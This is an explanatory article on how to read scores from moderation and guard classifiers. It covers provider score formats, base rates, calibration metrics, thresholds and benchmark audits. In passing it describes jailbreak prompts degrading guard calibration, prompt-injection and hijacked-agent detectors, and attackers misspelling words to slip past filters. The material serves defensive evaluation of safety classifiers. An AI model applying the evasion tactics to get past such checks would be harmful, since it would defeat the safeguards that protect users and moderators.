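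According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the company shut down text-moderation-007 on October 27, 2025 and directed developers to the omni-moderation model. Developers can request the dated version, omni-moderation-2024-09-26, or a name ending in "latest", which OpenAI can point to a newer model at any time. The dated name is much more useful to a reviewer comparing scores over several months. The war-film record lists the model only as "omni-moderation-latest", so someone reading it a year later would have to find out separately which model that was.

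OpenAI warns of continuous upgrades, but its June 2026 document still describes the September 2024 model, and its changelog from June to early November 2026 lists no newer general moderation model. Outsiders have therefore had little chance to test the 2024 claim that scores would be more consistent from one model to the next.

### Google's two scores

Google publishes a sample record for a blocked chatbot response, with a probability and a severity for each of four categories:

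| Category | Probability | Severity | Blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous content | 0.954 (high) | 0.434 (medium) | Yes |
| Hate speech | 0.110 (negligible) | 0.285 (low) | No |
| Harassment | 0.111 (negligible) | 0.190 (negligible) | No |
| Sexually explicit | 0.229 (negligible) | 0.091 (negligible) | No |

The record shows very high confidence that the content belongs in the dangerous content category, but only moderate expected harm. It doesn't include the setting that determines whether the filter blocks content with those ratings.

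By default, Google's Cloud interface blocks a response if either the probability or the severity score reaches the developer's chosen level. At "high", the probability of 0.954 would block this response, whatever the severity. At "medium", either score would be enough. At "low", the hate speech rating would also trigger a block, because its severity is low even though its probability is negligible. The filter blocked only dangerous content, so the developer had probably chosen "medium" or "high".

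The named levels are harder to interpret than they look, because Google doesn't publish the numbers that separate them. A second sample rates a response for harassment at a probability of 0.716 and a severity of 0.308, and both count as medium. Since a severity of 0.285 counts as low, the line between low and medium severity seems to fall between 0.285 and 0.308, if every category uses the same lines. A probability of 0.229 is still negligible. Google puts a severity of 0.31 in the same level as 0.43, though a reviewer might take 0.31 to mean that the content is fairly mild.

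The prompt for that second sample asked for five disrespectful things to say to the universe after stubbing a toe in the dark, and the developer had told the model to be as mean as possible. Google defines harassment as abusive comments that target another individual. Going by the prompt, the target was the universe, so a human reviewer would probably overrule the block.

Google also describes probability in more than one way. Its Cloud documentation refers to the likelihood that a response is "associated with" a harm, while its guide to the Gemini Developer API refers to the probability that content is unsafe. A doctor's explanation of overdose symptoms is associated with harm but may be safe, so a high score for it would be correct under the first description and could be a false alarm under the second.

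### One threshold name, different results

Google offers its models through two main programming interfaces, the Gemini Developer API and the Agent Platform on Google Cloud (formerly Vertex AI). According to Google's documentation for app developers, both return a category, a probability level and a marker for whether that rating caused a block. Only the Agent Platform adds the severity level and the two numerical scores.

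The two interfaces can also treat the same text differently. Suppose a chatbot writes a history of a massacre, and the filter rates it low for probability and high for severity. If the developer has chosen to block only "high" content, the Agent Platform would block the text, because its default rule uses both scores. The Gemini Developer API would let it through, because it blocks on probability alone. A filter configured on the settings page in the Google Cloud console would also let it through, because that page has no option to use severity.

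When one of Google's filters blocks a response, Google deletes the text from the record, and the Developer API returns an error without the blocked content. A moderator might then have only the probability of 0.954, and couldn't check it unless the developer had kept the text another way. Developers can avoid this by turning off automatic blocking while keeping the ratings, and holding back risky responses themselves. On the Cloud service, however, Google restricts that option to certain users for some models.

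The setting called "off" works differently. It stops the blocking and also removes the ratings, and it is the default for recent Gemini models. An item with no rating may simply come from an app whose developer never switched the filter on. (Google's Cloud page also marks "medium and above" as the default in one of its examples, so a developer would do well to set the level explicitly.)

Google's filters for child sexual abuse material and sensitive personal data have no scores, and developers can't adjust them. A block from either filter leaves only a reason code. The missing score is not a sign of doubt about the block.

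### Azure's severity scale

Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety returns a severity level for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, but no confidence score. A reviewer therefore can't tell whether a level of 4 was an obvious case or a close call between 3 and 5.

Microsoft bases severity on the consequences of showing the content. The scale therefore suits a service that decides what an audience should see, but some levels have surprising meanings.

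On Microsoft's hate scale, level 2 covers content with "positive characterization or protection" of identity groups. A post defending a religious minority could get a higher score than "I hate cats", Microsoft's example of level 0. The example for level 2 is "I hate you", which doesn't fit the description. Level 3 covers prejudiced and stereotypical statements. Customers can ask for a shorter scale that merges each pair of neighbouring levels. Levels 2 and 3 both become 2 on that scale, so a moderator who sees a 2 can't tell whether the author was defending a group or stereotyping it.

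The self-harm scale can be more dangerous to misread. Microsoft's example for level 3 is a person who is struggling with thoughts of self-harm a month after a friend's suicide and asks for advice. Level 5 includes a bully telling someone to kill themselves. This order is reasonable for deciding what other people should see, because the bully's message could do more harm to its readers. But the bereaved person may need help more urgently than anyone else in the queue. If a platform sorts self-harm cases by this number and staff start with the highest, that person could wait behind many abusive messages.

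Microsoft's newer Foundry platform, where customers build AI applications, uses four named levels: safe, low, medium and high. Microsoft puts the same plea for help at "low", which it describes as mildly harmful material. "Low" still includes speech that protects identity groups, and its image examples include material from the "No Hate Speech" movement.

The Foundry documentation also seems to contain a mistake about thresholds. It describes "low" as the least restrictive setting and "high" as the most restrictive, but "low" flags everything from low severity upwards and "high" flags only the most severe content. The descriptions of what each setting flags make sense, so the restrictiveness labels are probably reversed. A developer who relied on those labels and chose "high" to be careful would flag less content than with any other active setting.

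Microsoft's *Transparency Note*, in a copy from late 2024, gives no general estimate of the service's accuracy because performance depends on the customer's data and use. It also warns that the service might be unable to judge content in context, and advises customers to use the scores to support people's decisions instead of fully automating the process.

### Three numbers for one sentence

This table shows how much the three services' results can differ for the sentence "I want to kill them." The OpenAI scores are the published results from text-moderation-007. The other rows use the categories and levels that best fit Google's and Microsoft's definitions, and the Google numbers are invented.

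| Service | Likely category | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, text-moderation-007 | Violence | Confidence 0.997 |
| | Harassment/threatening | Confidence 0.57 |
| | Harassment | Confidence 0.52 |
| Google, Agent Platform | Harassment | Probability 0.96 (high), severity 0.40 (medium) |
| Google, Gemini Developer API | Harassment | Probability high |
| Azure AI Content Safety | Violence | Severity 4 of 7 |

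Providers can put the same content in different categories. OpenAI and Microsoft both have a violence category, but the four categories that Google Cloud customers can configure don't include one. Google's definition of harassment covers threats, while Microsoft lists threats of violent acts at level 4 of its violence scale. Microsoft's *Transparency Note* treats the insult "you are an idiot" as hate at level 2, but under OpenAI's definitions it would be harassment, because it doesn't target a protected characteristic.

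A platform that uses both services can't meaningfully put their scores on a common scale, because OpenAI's number expresses confidence in a category and Microsoft's expresses the harm of showing the content. Dividing Azure's 4 by 7 gives 0.57, the same as OpenAI's score for threatening harassment, but the match is meaningless. Converting both to "medium" would hide the difference in what they measure. A reviewer also can't tell from any of these numbers whether the writer was threatening the neighbours or complaining about aphids.

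### Missing thresholds, base rates and calibration curves

All three companies explain their categories in some detail, but they publish much less of what someone would need to check a score. OpenAI doesn't publish its flag thresholds, so a reviewer can't tell whether a flagged item was just over the threshold or far above it. Google likewise doesn't publish the cutoffs between its levels. Microsoft provides descriptions and examples for its levels, but a platform would still need test results to know how often the model assigns the level a person would choose.

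The base rate of the test data, meaning the share of test items that were violations, is also missing. Of the three providers, only OpenAI includes accuracy results by category in its documentation for these services, but a developer can't use them to estimate precision on a particular website. That requires the miss rate and the false-alarm rate at the threshold in use, along with the share of violations on that website. AUPRC combines results from every threshold into one number, so a developer can't recover those rates from it.

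None of the documents includes a calibration curve, which groups test items by score and plots the share of real violations in each group. The curve would show whether OpenAI's confidence scores or Google's probabilities match the actual rates of violations, which is what a moderator most needs to know about them. For Azure, a table comparing the model's severity levels with those chosen by human raters would serve a similar purpose.

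Microsoft tells customers to measure false alarms and misses on their own data, and suggests starting with 50 items per category. Fifty items are enough to reveal a serious problem but too few for a precise estimate. If the service wrongly flagged 5 out of 50 harmless posts, the observed false-alarm rate would be 10%, but the true rate could plausibly be from about 4% to 21%. On a forum with 10,000 harmless posts a day, that range would mean roughly 400 to 2,100 false alarms for the moderators to read.

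## What probability theory says about reading a score

Even if the forum got a calibration curve from its provider showing that about 86% of posts scoring 0.86 for threats were threats, the moderator looking at the brick post would still need to know which posts went into the curve and how common threats are on the forum. Probability theory determines what a score can mean at best and which other numbers a reviewer needs alongside it, but nobody can tell from the theory alone whether a classifier is any good.

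### Calibration and ranking

A classifier is calibrated if, for every score s,

P(violation | score = s) = s

The left side is the share of violations among items with score s. That share depends on the items as well as the classifier, so the same classifier can be calibrated on one website and badly miscalibrated on another.

Published figures often use the slightly different definition in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017). This definition compares a model's confidence in its verdict with how often the verdict is right. If the forum's classifier scores a post 0.10 for threats and labels it harmless, its confidence in that verdict is 0.90.

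Ranking is a separate ability, usually measured by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of violations caught against the false-alarm rate as the threshold falls. AUROC equals the chance that a randomly chosen violation scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless item, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. Unlike AUPRC, it doesn't change when violations become rarer.

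Like AUPRC, AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so a classifier can have a perfect AUROC even when its probabilities are badly wrong. If 100 threats all score 0.30 and 100 harmless posts all score 0.10, AUROC is 1, but the forum's threshold of 0.70 would catch none of the threats. A threshold of 0.20 would catch them all without flagging any harmless posts. If the classifier instead gave all 200 posts a score of 0.50, it would be perfectly calibrated, since half of them are threats, but its scores wouldn't help a reviewer tell the threats from the harmless posts.

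Something close to the first case happens with real models. In *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models*, Messoudi and Mansar (2026) ran the smallest Qwen3Guard model on a set of prompts, half of which were prompt injections (instructions meant to hijack a model). AUROC was 0.968, which is excellent. With a threshold of 0.15, the model let through all of the harmless prompts and, going by the published rates, about nine in ten of the attacks. When the researchers instead applied a threshold chosen from labelled examples to the same scores, the model let through 93% of the harmless prompts but only about one in seven of the attacks.

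### Averaging the gaps

Expected calibration error (ECE) condenses a calibration curve into one number. Software sorts the items into bins of similar confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and weights each gap by the bin's share of the items:

ECE = Σ (items in bin / all items) × |accuracy − average confidence|

Suppose the forum's staff check 200 flagged posts that fall into two bins.

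| Posts | Confidence that the post is a threat | Really threats | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.95 | 80 | 0.15 |
| 100 | 0.65 | 60 | 0.05 |

ECE is 0.5 × 0.15 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.10. In other words, the scores are off by 10 percentage points on average.

ECE doesn't show the direction of the error. Here the classifier is overconfident, but an underconfident one could have the same ECE. ECE also depends on the choice of bins. If 80 of the second 100 posts had been threats, the gaps would be 0.15 in opposite directions and ECE would be 0.15. But if all 200 of those posts were in one bin, average confidence and accuracy would both be 0.80, so ECE would be zero.

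For a reviewer, the worst problem with ECE is that most items in live traffic are harmless and have low scores. Suppose 9,900 of 10,000 posts score 0.01, and 1% of them are violations, which matches their score. The other 100 posts score 0.90, but only 40 are violations, a gap of 0.50. Because those posts are 1% of the total, ECE is 0.01 × 0.50 = 0.005. A vendor could truthfully advertise a calibration error of half a percentage point, while the moderators, who see only the 100 high-scoring posts, find that most of them are harmless. The maximum calibration error, which Guo and colleagues also define, is the largest gap in any bin, which is 0.50 here. However, a bin with only a few items can have a large gap by chance.

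The Brier score avoids bins altogether. It is the average squared difference between the score and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise, so lower is better. For the 200 flagged posts:

- The posts at 0.95 contribute 80 × 0.05² + 20 × 0.95² = 18.25.
- The posts at 0.65 contribute 60 × 0.35² + 40 × 0.65² = 24.25.
- The Brier score is (18.25 + 24.25) / 200 = 0.2125.

If the classifier had given the two groups 0.80 and 0.60, their true rates, the Brier score would have been 0.20. If it had given all 200 posts 0.70, their overall rate, ECE would also have been zero, but the Brier score would have been 0.21. The Brier score therefore improves when a calibrated classifier separates likely threats from less likely ones, while ECE stays at zero.

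A Brier score needs a comparison to be meaningful. If one message in a thousand is a violation, a program that scores every message zero gets a near-perfect Brier score of 0.001.

### When violations are rare

Suppose a classifier with a 10% miss rate and a 1% false-alarm rate checks a million messages, of which 0.1% are violations.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
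| Harmless | 9,990 | 989,010 | 999,000 |
| Total | 10,890 | 989,110 | 1,000,000 |

Precision is 900 out of 10,890, or about 8%. Eleven of every twelve flags are false alarms, because 1% of an enormous number of harmless messages is far more than 90% of a small number of violations. The general formula, with the base rate written as b, is:

precision = b × (1 − miss rate) / [b × (1 − miss rate) + (1 − b) × false-alarm rate]

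With the two error rates unchanged, precision depends entirely on the base rate:

| Share of messages that are violations | Precision |
|---|---|
| 50% | 98.9% |
| 10% | 90.9% |
| 1% | 47.6% |
| 0.1% | 8.3% |
| 0.01% | 0.9% |

A developer who tests on an evenly balanced dataset gets the result in the first row, but a moderator may be working under the conditions in the fourth. Expecting a good detector's flags to be mostly correct, however rare the thing it detects, is the base-rate fallacy. Some researchers now guard against it by reporting precision at a realistic base rate. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for monitoring language models, uses 8%.

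Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, reviewed eleven evaluations of software that detects hijacked or misbehaving AI agents. In test sets that mixed normal and abnormal behaviour, between 16% and 86% of the items were abnormal. They then calculated that one of their own detectors, which had a respectable AUROC of 0.879, would have a precision of only 7.6% if 2% of sessions were attacks. That is about twelve false alarms for every attack it correctly flagged.

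Precision also depends on how many of the harmless items look suspicious. When Abbasi and colleagues varied the share of harmless sessions that did, precision at the same 2% attack rate ranged from 3.9% to 11.7%. A week when everybody on the forum is discussing a stabbing in the news could lower precision in a similar way.

A flag is still useful when precision is low. In the million messages, a random message has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being a violation, and a flagged one has about a 1 in 12 chance. Reviewers can find 900 of the 1,000 violations by reading the 10,890 flagged messages, which is hard work but feasible, unlike reading all million. But a reviewer would be wrong to assume, on opening a flagged message, that its author probably did something wrong. For half of the flags to be correct, with the same miss rate, the classifier would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.09%.

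### Moving a score from test data to live traffic

The base rate affects scores in the same way as it affects flags. Suppose the forum's provider calibrated its classifier on test data in which half the posts were harmful, and 90% of the test posts scoring 0.90 were harmful. If only 1% of the forum's posts are harmful, a post scoring 0.90 there has about an 8% probability of being harmful.

The calculation is easiest with odds, which are the probability of a violation divided by the probability of no violation. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, then becomes a multiplication:

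odds given the score = odds before the score × strength of the evidence

1. On the test data, a score of 0.90 means odds of 0.90 / 0.10, or 9 to 1.
2. Before anyone saw the score, the odds were 1 to 1, because half the posts were harmful. The strength of the evidence is therefore 9, meaning that harmful posts get this score nine times as often as harmless ones.
3. On the forum, the odds before the score are 1 to 99.
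4. Multiplying by 9 gives 9 to 99, or 1 to 11, which is a probability of 1 in 12, or 8.3%.

(It is a coincidence that this matches the precision in the million messages.) Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002) give the same correction in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities* as a single formula. For a score s, a test base rate b and a live base rate b′:

corrected score = s(b′/b) / [s(b′/b) + (1 − s)(1 − b′)/(1 − b)]

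For the forum this is 0.018 / (0.018 + 0.198), which is again 8.3%. Other scores change just as dramatically:

| Score calibrated on half-harmful data | Probability when 1% of posts are harmful |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1% |
| 0.90 | 8% |
| 0.98 | 33% |
| 0.99 | 50% |
| 0.999 | 91% |

In the last few rows, a difference in the second or third decimal place of the score can change the probability a lot. Scores of 0.98 and 0.99 mean nearly the same thing on the test data, but on the forum they correspond to probabilities of 33% and 50%. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) explains this using log-odds. The correction subtracts a fixed amount (here 4.6) from every log-odds, so an error in the log-odds stays the same size, but the resulting error in the probability can grow or shrink. The correction can't change a score of exactly 0 or 1, even one produced by rounding, because multiplying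 zero or infinite odds doesn't change them.

To use the formula, the forum needs to know its base rate. Staff could label a random sample, but at 0.1% they would expect only ten violations in 10,000 posts. Saerens and colleagues offer a method that needs no new labels. It corrects all the live scores using a guessed base rate, takes the average corrected score as a better guess, and repeats until the estimate stops changing. They trained a network on balanced artificial data and ran it on data in which one class made up 10%. The method estimated 14.7%, and accuracy rose from 90.1% to 93.6%. The gain is useful, but an error of almost five points would be far too large for estimating a base rate of 0.1%.

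Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem (2026), in *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets*, tried a version of this on Jev, a commercial model that answers questions with probabilities instead of text. Their version reduced calibration error on hate speech by 1.8 percentage points, but recalibrating with labelled examples helped much more.

The correction assumes that only the proportions of harmful and harmless posts differ between the forum and the test data, and that posts within each class are similar in both. Saerens and colleagues point out that this requires choosing the training examples by their labels alone. Active learning, which OpenAI uses for its moderation models, breaks that condition because it selects some examples based on their scores.

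Attackers deliberately change how violating messages score. Suppose half of the people who write violating messages learn to misspell words until their messages score like ordinary ones. Of the 1,000 violations in the million messages, the classifier now flags 455 instead of 900, and precision falls from 8.3% to 4.4%. The base rate is still 0.1%, so a formula that adjusts only for base rates makes no correction. A low score is also weaker evidence that a message is not a violation, but the moderators won't notice because they never see low-scoring messages.

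Lenders have a similar problem, because they may know roughly how many borrowers will default next year but not which ones. According to *Recalibrating binary probabilistic classifiers* (2025), which discusses lenders' methods, the right correction to the scores depends on what kind of change someone assumes has taken place. Unlabelled scores alone can't show which kind of change occurred, so a platform that suspects evasion needs people to label new examples.

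### Where to put the threshold

Once a score is a believable probability, the best threshold follows from what the two kinds of error cost. If a post has a probability p of being a violation, flagging it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × the cost of a false alarm. Leaving it alone has an expected cost of p × the cost of a miss. The two are equal when:

p = cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

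Elkan (2001) derives a more general version in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, which allows correct decisions to have costs too. If missing a threat is 49 times as bad as a false alarm, the forum should flag any post with at least a 1/50 (0.02) probability of being a threat. If wrongly flagging a post as spam is three times as bad as missing spam, the spam threshold should be 3/4 (0.75). If the forum used 0.75 for both, it would let through a post with a 70% chance of being a threat, while using 0.02 for both would send moderators large numbers of ordinary adverts.

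A pipeline that can send posts to a human reviewer has a third choice, which Yadav treats as having a fixed cost. It should choose review whenever that cost is lower than the expected cost of either automatic decision. This gives two thresholds, one for review and one for removal. The table below uses invented costs, with a review set at 1 unit.

| Category | Cost of a miss | Cost of a wrongful removal | Cheapest policy |
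|---|---|---|---|
| Threats | 100 | 20 | Review from 0.01 to 0.95, remove above |
| Insults | 2 | 20 | Review from 0.50 to 0.95, remove above |
| Spam | 0.5 | 20 | Never review, remove above 0.98 |

The calculation assumes that reviewers are always right, which overstates their accuracy. It also treats every threat as equally serious, although a bomb threat is worse than a threat to a windscreen. In Elkan's example, the cost of a wrong decision depends on the size of a credit card payment, so it can be rational to refuse a very large payment even if it is probably legitimate. A severity field could serve the same purpose as the payment's size, provided that someone has decided how much weight to give each level.

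Running the calculation backwards is a good way to check an existing threshold. The forum sends posts to review from 0.70. If its scores are calibrated on its own traffic, that threshold makes sense only if a review is 70% as bad as a missed threat, which is absurd. But if the scores are calibrated on test data in which half the posts are harmful, and 1% of the forum's posts are threats, a score of 0.70 corresponds to a probability of 2.3%. The threshold then implies that a missed threat is about 43 times as bad as a review, which is defensible. Nobody could tell from the threshold alone which of these trade-offs the forum had made.

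Platforms can also choose a threshold without treating scores as probabilities. Messoudi and Mansar tested candidate thresholds on labelled examples and accepted one only if there was strong statistical evidence that the share of violations among the items let through was below a chosen limit. To be 90% confident that this share is no more than 5%, a platform must label at least 45 items below the threshold and find no violations. For a limit of 0.1%, the minimum is 2,302 items.

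### Temperature scaling and isotonic regression

Neural networks tend to be overconfident, and Guo and colleagues suggest a reason. Once a network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, it can still reduce its training loss by becoming more certain about them. As a result, its accuracy on new examples may rise while its probabilities become less reliable.

Temperature scaling is a remedy for miscalibrated scores that divides every logit by a single number T. Developers choose the T that best fits the scores to a set of labelled examples. When each category is scored separately, the logit is the log-odds of the score. A score of 0.95 has log-odds of 2.94, and at T = 2 this becomes 1.47, which is a score of 0.81.

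In the earlier example of 200 flagged posts, this moves the group at 0.95 to 0.81, against a true rate of 0.80, and the group at 0.65 to 0.58, against a true rate of 0.60. ECE drops from 0.10 to about 0.02. The forum would have to adjust any thresholds to match the new scores, or it would stop blocking posts that it used to block.

Temperature scaling never changes the order of the scores for a category, so it can't help a classifier that confuses jokes with threats. It can't correct for a different base rate either, because it pulls every score towards 0.5. At T = 2, a post that scored 0.05 rises to 0.19, the wrong direction if violations are rarer than in the test data. Platt scaling, an older method, multiplies the log-odds by one number and adds another. The added number can correct for the base rate, and for the forum it would be −4.6.

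*Typed Decision Probabilities Can Fail Silently* (Zhou, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows how much fitting a temperature can improve decisions based on a model's probabilities. The researchers gave 13 models problems with known answers, such as the chance that a token drawn from a described bag is red, and applied fixed thresholds to the models' probabilities. Three models made worse decisions than a rule that ignored the text, with both question formats the researchers tried. Most of the scores that did worse than this rule still rose and fell with the true probabilities, but on the wrong scale. After the researchers fitted a temperature on half of the bag problems, 12 of the 13 models beat the rule on the other half with at least one format.

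Isotonic regression is more flexible. It replaces each score with the share of violations found among labelled items with similar scores, on the condition that a higher score never gets a lower value. Suppose four equally large groups have these results:

| Original score | Share that were violations | New score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 5% | 0.05 |
| 0.40 | 20% | 0.175 |
| 0.60 | 15% | 0.175 |
| 0.80 | 60% | 0.60 |

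The second and third groups are in the wrong order, so the method merges them and uses their average. It can correct distortions that a single temperature can't, such as scores that are accurate at the top of the range but far too high in the middle. But it needs more labelled data, and it can give different scores the same value, as it did here with 0.40 and 0.60. It is also unreliable where there are few examples. If only five labelled posts score above 0.95 and all five are threats, every later post in that range gets a score of 1.

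Extra flexibility doesn't always improve calibration. Guo and colleagues found that temperature scaling beat isotonic regression on most of their image datasets, and that the two performed about equally on text. In Yadav's moderation test, isotonic regression reduced calibration error from 0.33 to a still substantial 0.13, measured against the share of human raters who called a comment toxic.

Neither method can recover information that is missing from the scores. Na found that a reasoning guard gave 99.8% of items a score of practically 0 or 1. Rescaling could turn all the scores near 1 into 0.8, but a reviewer still couldn't tell which of those items were close calls.

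Both methods also assume that new items resemble the labelled ones. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) cites a large comparison in which accuracy and calibration both got worse when the data changed. A hosted model can also change while its name stays the same. When Zhou and colleagues put the same questions to one hosted model about 11 days apart, 6.5% of the threshold decisions changed, so a correction fitted to the first set of answers might not have suited the second.

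### From the average to one post

If the score of 0.86 is calibrated, then 86 of every 100 posts with that score are threats. The chance that the brick post is a threat is also 86%, but only for somebody who knows nothing about the post except its score.

Two calibrated classifiers can give the same post different scores. In the example of the 200 flagged posts, a classifier that gave the two groups 0.80 and 0.60 would be calibrated, and so would one that gave every post 0.70. A post in the first group would get 0.80 from one and 0.70 from the other. Both scores are correct, because each is the average for a different set of posts. A moderator who reads the thread and learns that the poster and Dan are brothers who insult each other every day has put the post into a much smaller set, and the classifier's 0.86 gives very little information about that set.

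An average can also hide differences between groups. Suppose 1,000 posts score 0.80, and 800 of them are violations. Half the posts are in standard English and half are in a dialect that was rare in the training data. If 95% of the standard English posts are violations but only 65% of the dialect posts are, the score is perfectly calibrated overall, yet a flagged post in the dialect is seven times as likely to be a false alarm as one in standard English (35% against 5%). Someone would have to check each group separately to find this, and a small group may have too few labelled posts for a precise answer.

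A claim that a classifier is calibrated may not cover every category in the record. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) distinguishes among calibration for the highest-scoring category, for one particular category, and for all categories. If the forum's provider checked calibration only for the highest-scoring category, the check covers the brick post's 0.86 for threats but not its 0.31 for harassment.

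### Adding and multiplying scores

The brick post scored 0.86 for threats and 0.31 for harassment. Adding these gives 1.17, which can't be a probability. Probabilities can be added this way only when the two categories can never apply to the same post, but a threat is often also harassment.

Multiplying the two scores gives 0.27, which would be the chance that both categories apply if they were independent, but they almost certainly aren't. Even if both scores are perfectly calibrated probabilities for this post, the chance that both categories apply could be anywhere from 0.17 to 0.31, and the chance that at least one applies could be anywhere from 0.86 to 1. Many pipelines use the highest category score as the overall score. Here that is 0.86, the lowest possible chance that at least one category applies.

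Models' scores often break the rules of probability even where addition should work. Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, gave Jev 160 items, each with exactly one of three possible labels, and asked about each label separately. The three probabilities should have added up to 1, but their sum averaged 1.14. They also asked an open model, Qwen3.8-27B, whether a label applied and whether it did not apply. The probabilities of the model's first word favored "no" for both questions in 196 of 480 cases. Asking that model "Is this a threat?" could therefore produce a very different record from asking "Is this not a threat?" Calibration tests can miss this because they average over many items and usually ask each question in only one way.

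When a set of scores should add up to 1, checking the sum is an easy way to find errors without human labels. Zhou and colleagues give the example of four exclusive options with scores of 0.7, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. These add up to 1.3, so the scores must be wrong by at least 0.3 / 4 = 0.075 on average. The check can't show that scores are right, since four badly wrong scores can still add up to 1.

The same caution applies to a second classifier. In the million messages, a flag multiplies the odds of a violation by 90, because the classifier flags 90% of violations and 1% of harmless messages. If a second classifier had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently of the first, two flags would multiply the odds by 8,100, and the second flag would raise the probability from 8% to 89%. But if both classifiers were trained on similar data and wrongly flag the same song lyrics, the second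 flag adds almost nothing, and the probability stays close to 8%.

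## What benchmark tests found about calibration

None of the three providers publishes a calibration curve, so most of the evidence comes from outside researchers. They run a model on a benchmark (a public set of items with known labels) and compare its confidence with how often it is right. This is easiest with open models, because researchers can read the probability of the verdict token directly.

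Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) carried out the first systematic audit in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*. They tested nine guard models from 2023 and 2024 on twelve benchmarks, some of user prompts and others of chatbot responses. They left out commercial services such as OpenAI's because those scores can't simply be read as probabilities.

Every guard was poorly calibrated on average. WildGuard, from the Allen Institute for AI, was the best calibrated on prompts, with an average expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.144, and MD-Judge was the best on responses, with 0.114. The worst averages were 0.285 on prompts and 0.280 on responses. A guard with an ECE of 0.144 could be right about 81% of the time when its confidence is 95%.

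The results also varied widely between benchmarks. The first version of Llama Guard had an ECE of 0.090 on OpenAI's public test set but 0.681 on prompts from HarmBench, a collection of requests for harmful material. All 239 of those prompts are harmful, so the second figure mostly reflects how many the guard missed. A guard that is always 95% confident and catches 27% of them would have an ECE of 0.68, however well it did on ordinary messages. Some of the prompts ask for copyrighted text, which a guard's policy may not cover.

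Most of the guards were overconfident. On one set of 1,725 prompts, Llama Guard, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard gave most of their verdicts a confidence above 90%. But in an appendix, Liu and colleagues exempt MD-Judge and two versions of Nvidia's Aegis Guard, three of the nine guards, from the finding of overconfidence. The Aegis guards still had average ECEs of about 0.22 on prompts, so a reviewer who lowered every guard's confidence could make some scores less accurate.

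Very little text can produce a high risk score. The stricter Aegis guard gave a prompt consisting of a single space only a 0.29 probability of being safe, so a blank post on the forum would score 0.71 and get flagged. Llama Guard gave the single space a 0.76 probability of being safe, but gave the single word "unsafe" only 0.18.

### Jailbreaks and unfamiliar chatbots

A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get past a model's safety measures. The six guards that can judge prompts had an average ECE of 0.54 on jailbreak prompts, compared with about 0.21 on the ordinary prompt benchmarks. Jailbreaks made almost no difference when the guards judged responses, where the average ECE for all nine guards was about 0.20 with jailbreaks and 0.21 without. Liu and colleagues suggest that jailbreak prompts differ more from normal prompts than the resulting responses do from normal responses. That makes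 sense, because an attacker has to disguise the request but still wants a usable answer.

WildGuard's result on the jailbreak prompts shows that a high ECE can come from underconfidence. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.928, but its ECE was 0.349. With an F1 that high, at least 86% of the verdicts must have been right, so overconfidence can explain at most about 0.13 of the ECE. Most of the error must have come from verdicts that were right more often than the guard's confidence implied. In a review queue, many real attacks would therefore have middling scores and look borderline.

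A different problem with scores for responses is that the user's prompt can affect them. Liu and colleagues replaced chatbots' responses with a blank space and used three versions of Llama Guard to classify them. Each guard's average probability of "safe" was about 0.63 when the prompt was safe, but between 0.16 and 0.29 when the prompt was unsafe.

Lek and colleagues found the same problem in newer guards. They paired each of 250 safe responses with a safe prompt and then with an unsafe one. With the unsafe prompts, Qwen3Guard flagged 42 percentage points more of the responses, and WildGuard flagged 31 points more. ShieldGemma, which has separate instructions for judging responses, showed no increase. A moderator who sees a flag on a chatbot's reply should therefore check whether the reply itself is harmful or only the question was.

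Calibration also depended on which chatbot wrote the response. Llama Guard 2 had an ECE of 0.058 on responses from Qwen and 0.394 on those from Zephyr. These figures are imprecise, because each chatbot contributed only 33 to 69 responses, and ECE tends to be too high in small samples. If a bin contains four verdicts with 80% confidence, the gap between confidence and accuracy will average 16 percentage points even for a perfectly calibrated guard.

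Averages over all ten chatbots are more reliable. Three guards trained on responses from many chatbots averaged between 0.19 and 0.20. Five guards trained on a narrower source, such as Meta's own models, averaged between 0.25 and 0.32. A company that switches chatbots should therefore recheck its guard's scores, even if the guard hasn't changed.

### Low calibration error with many misses

Hu tested general-purpose language models and dedicated guard models on Safety-Flag, a benchmark in which the model must label each item as flagged or not flagged. It takes about 200 items from each of seven public benchmarks, with roughly equal numbers of harmful and harmless items. The items include jailbreak prompts, statements about social groups and descriptions of immoral acts.

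| Model | False-alarm rate | Miss rate | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| **General-purpose** | | | |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 18.6% | 8.7% | 0.126 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 27.2% | 7.5% | 0.168 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.1% | 26.1% | 0.195 |
| Mistral-7B | 40.3% | 10.2% | 0.197 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 9.8% | 54.1% | 0.127 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 84.8% | 7.7% | 0.368 |
| **Dedicated guards** | | | |
| Aegis 7B | 18.7% | 16.7% | 0.076 |
| WildGuard 7B | 13.1% | 10.9% | 0.092 |
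| Llama Guard 3 8B | 4.8% | 34.5% | 0.155 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 3.8% | 50.2% | 0.178 |

(The guards' figures leave out the benchmark of immoral acts, because content-safety guards aren't designed to judge it.)

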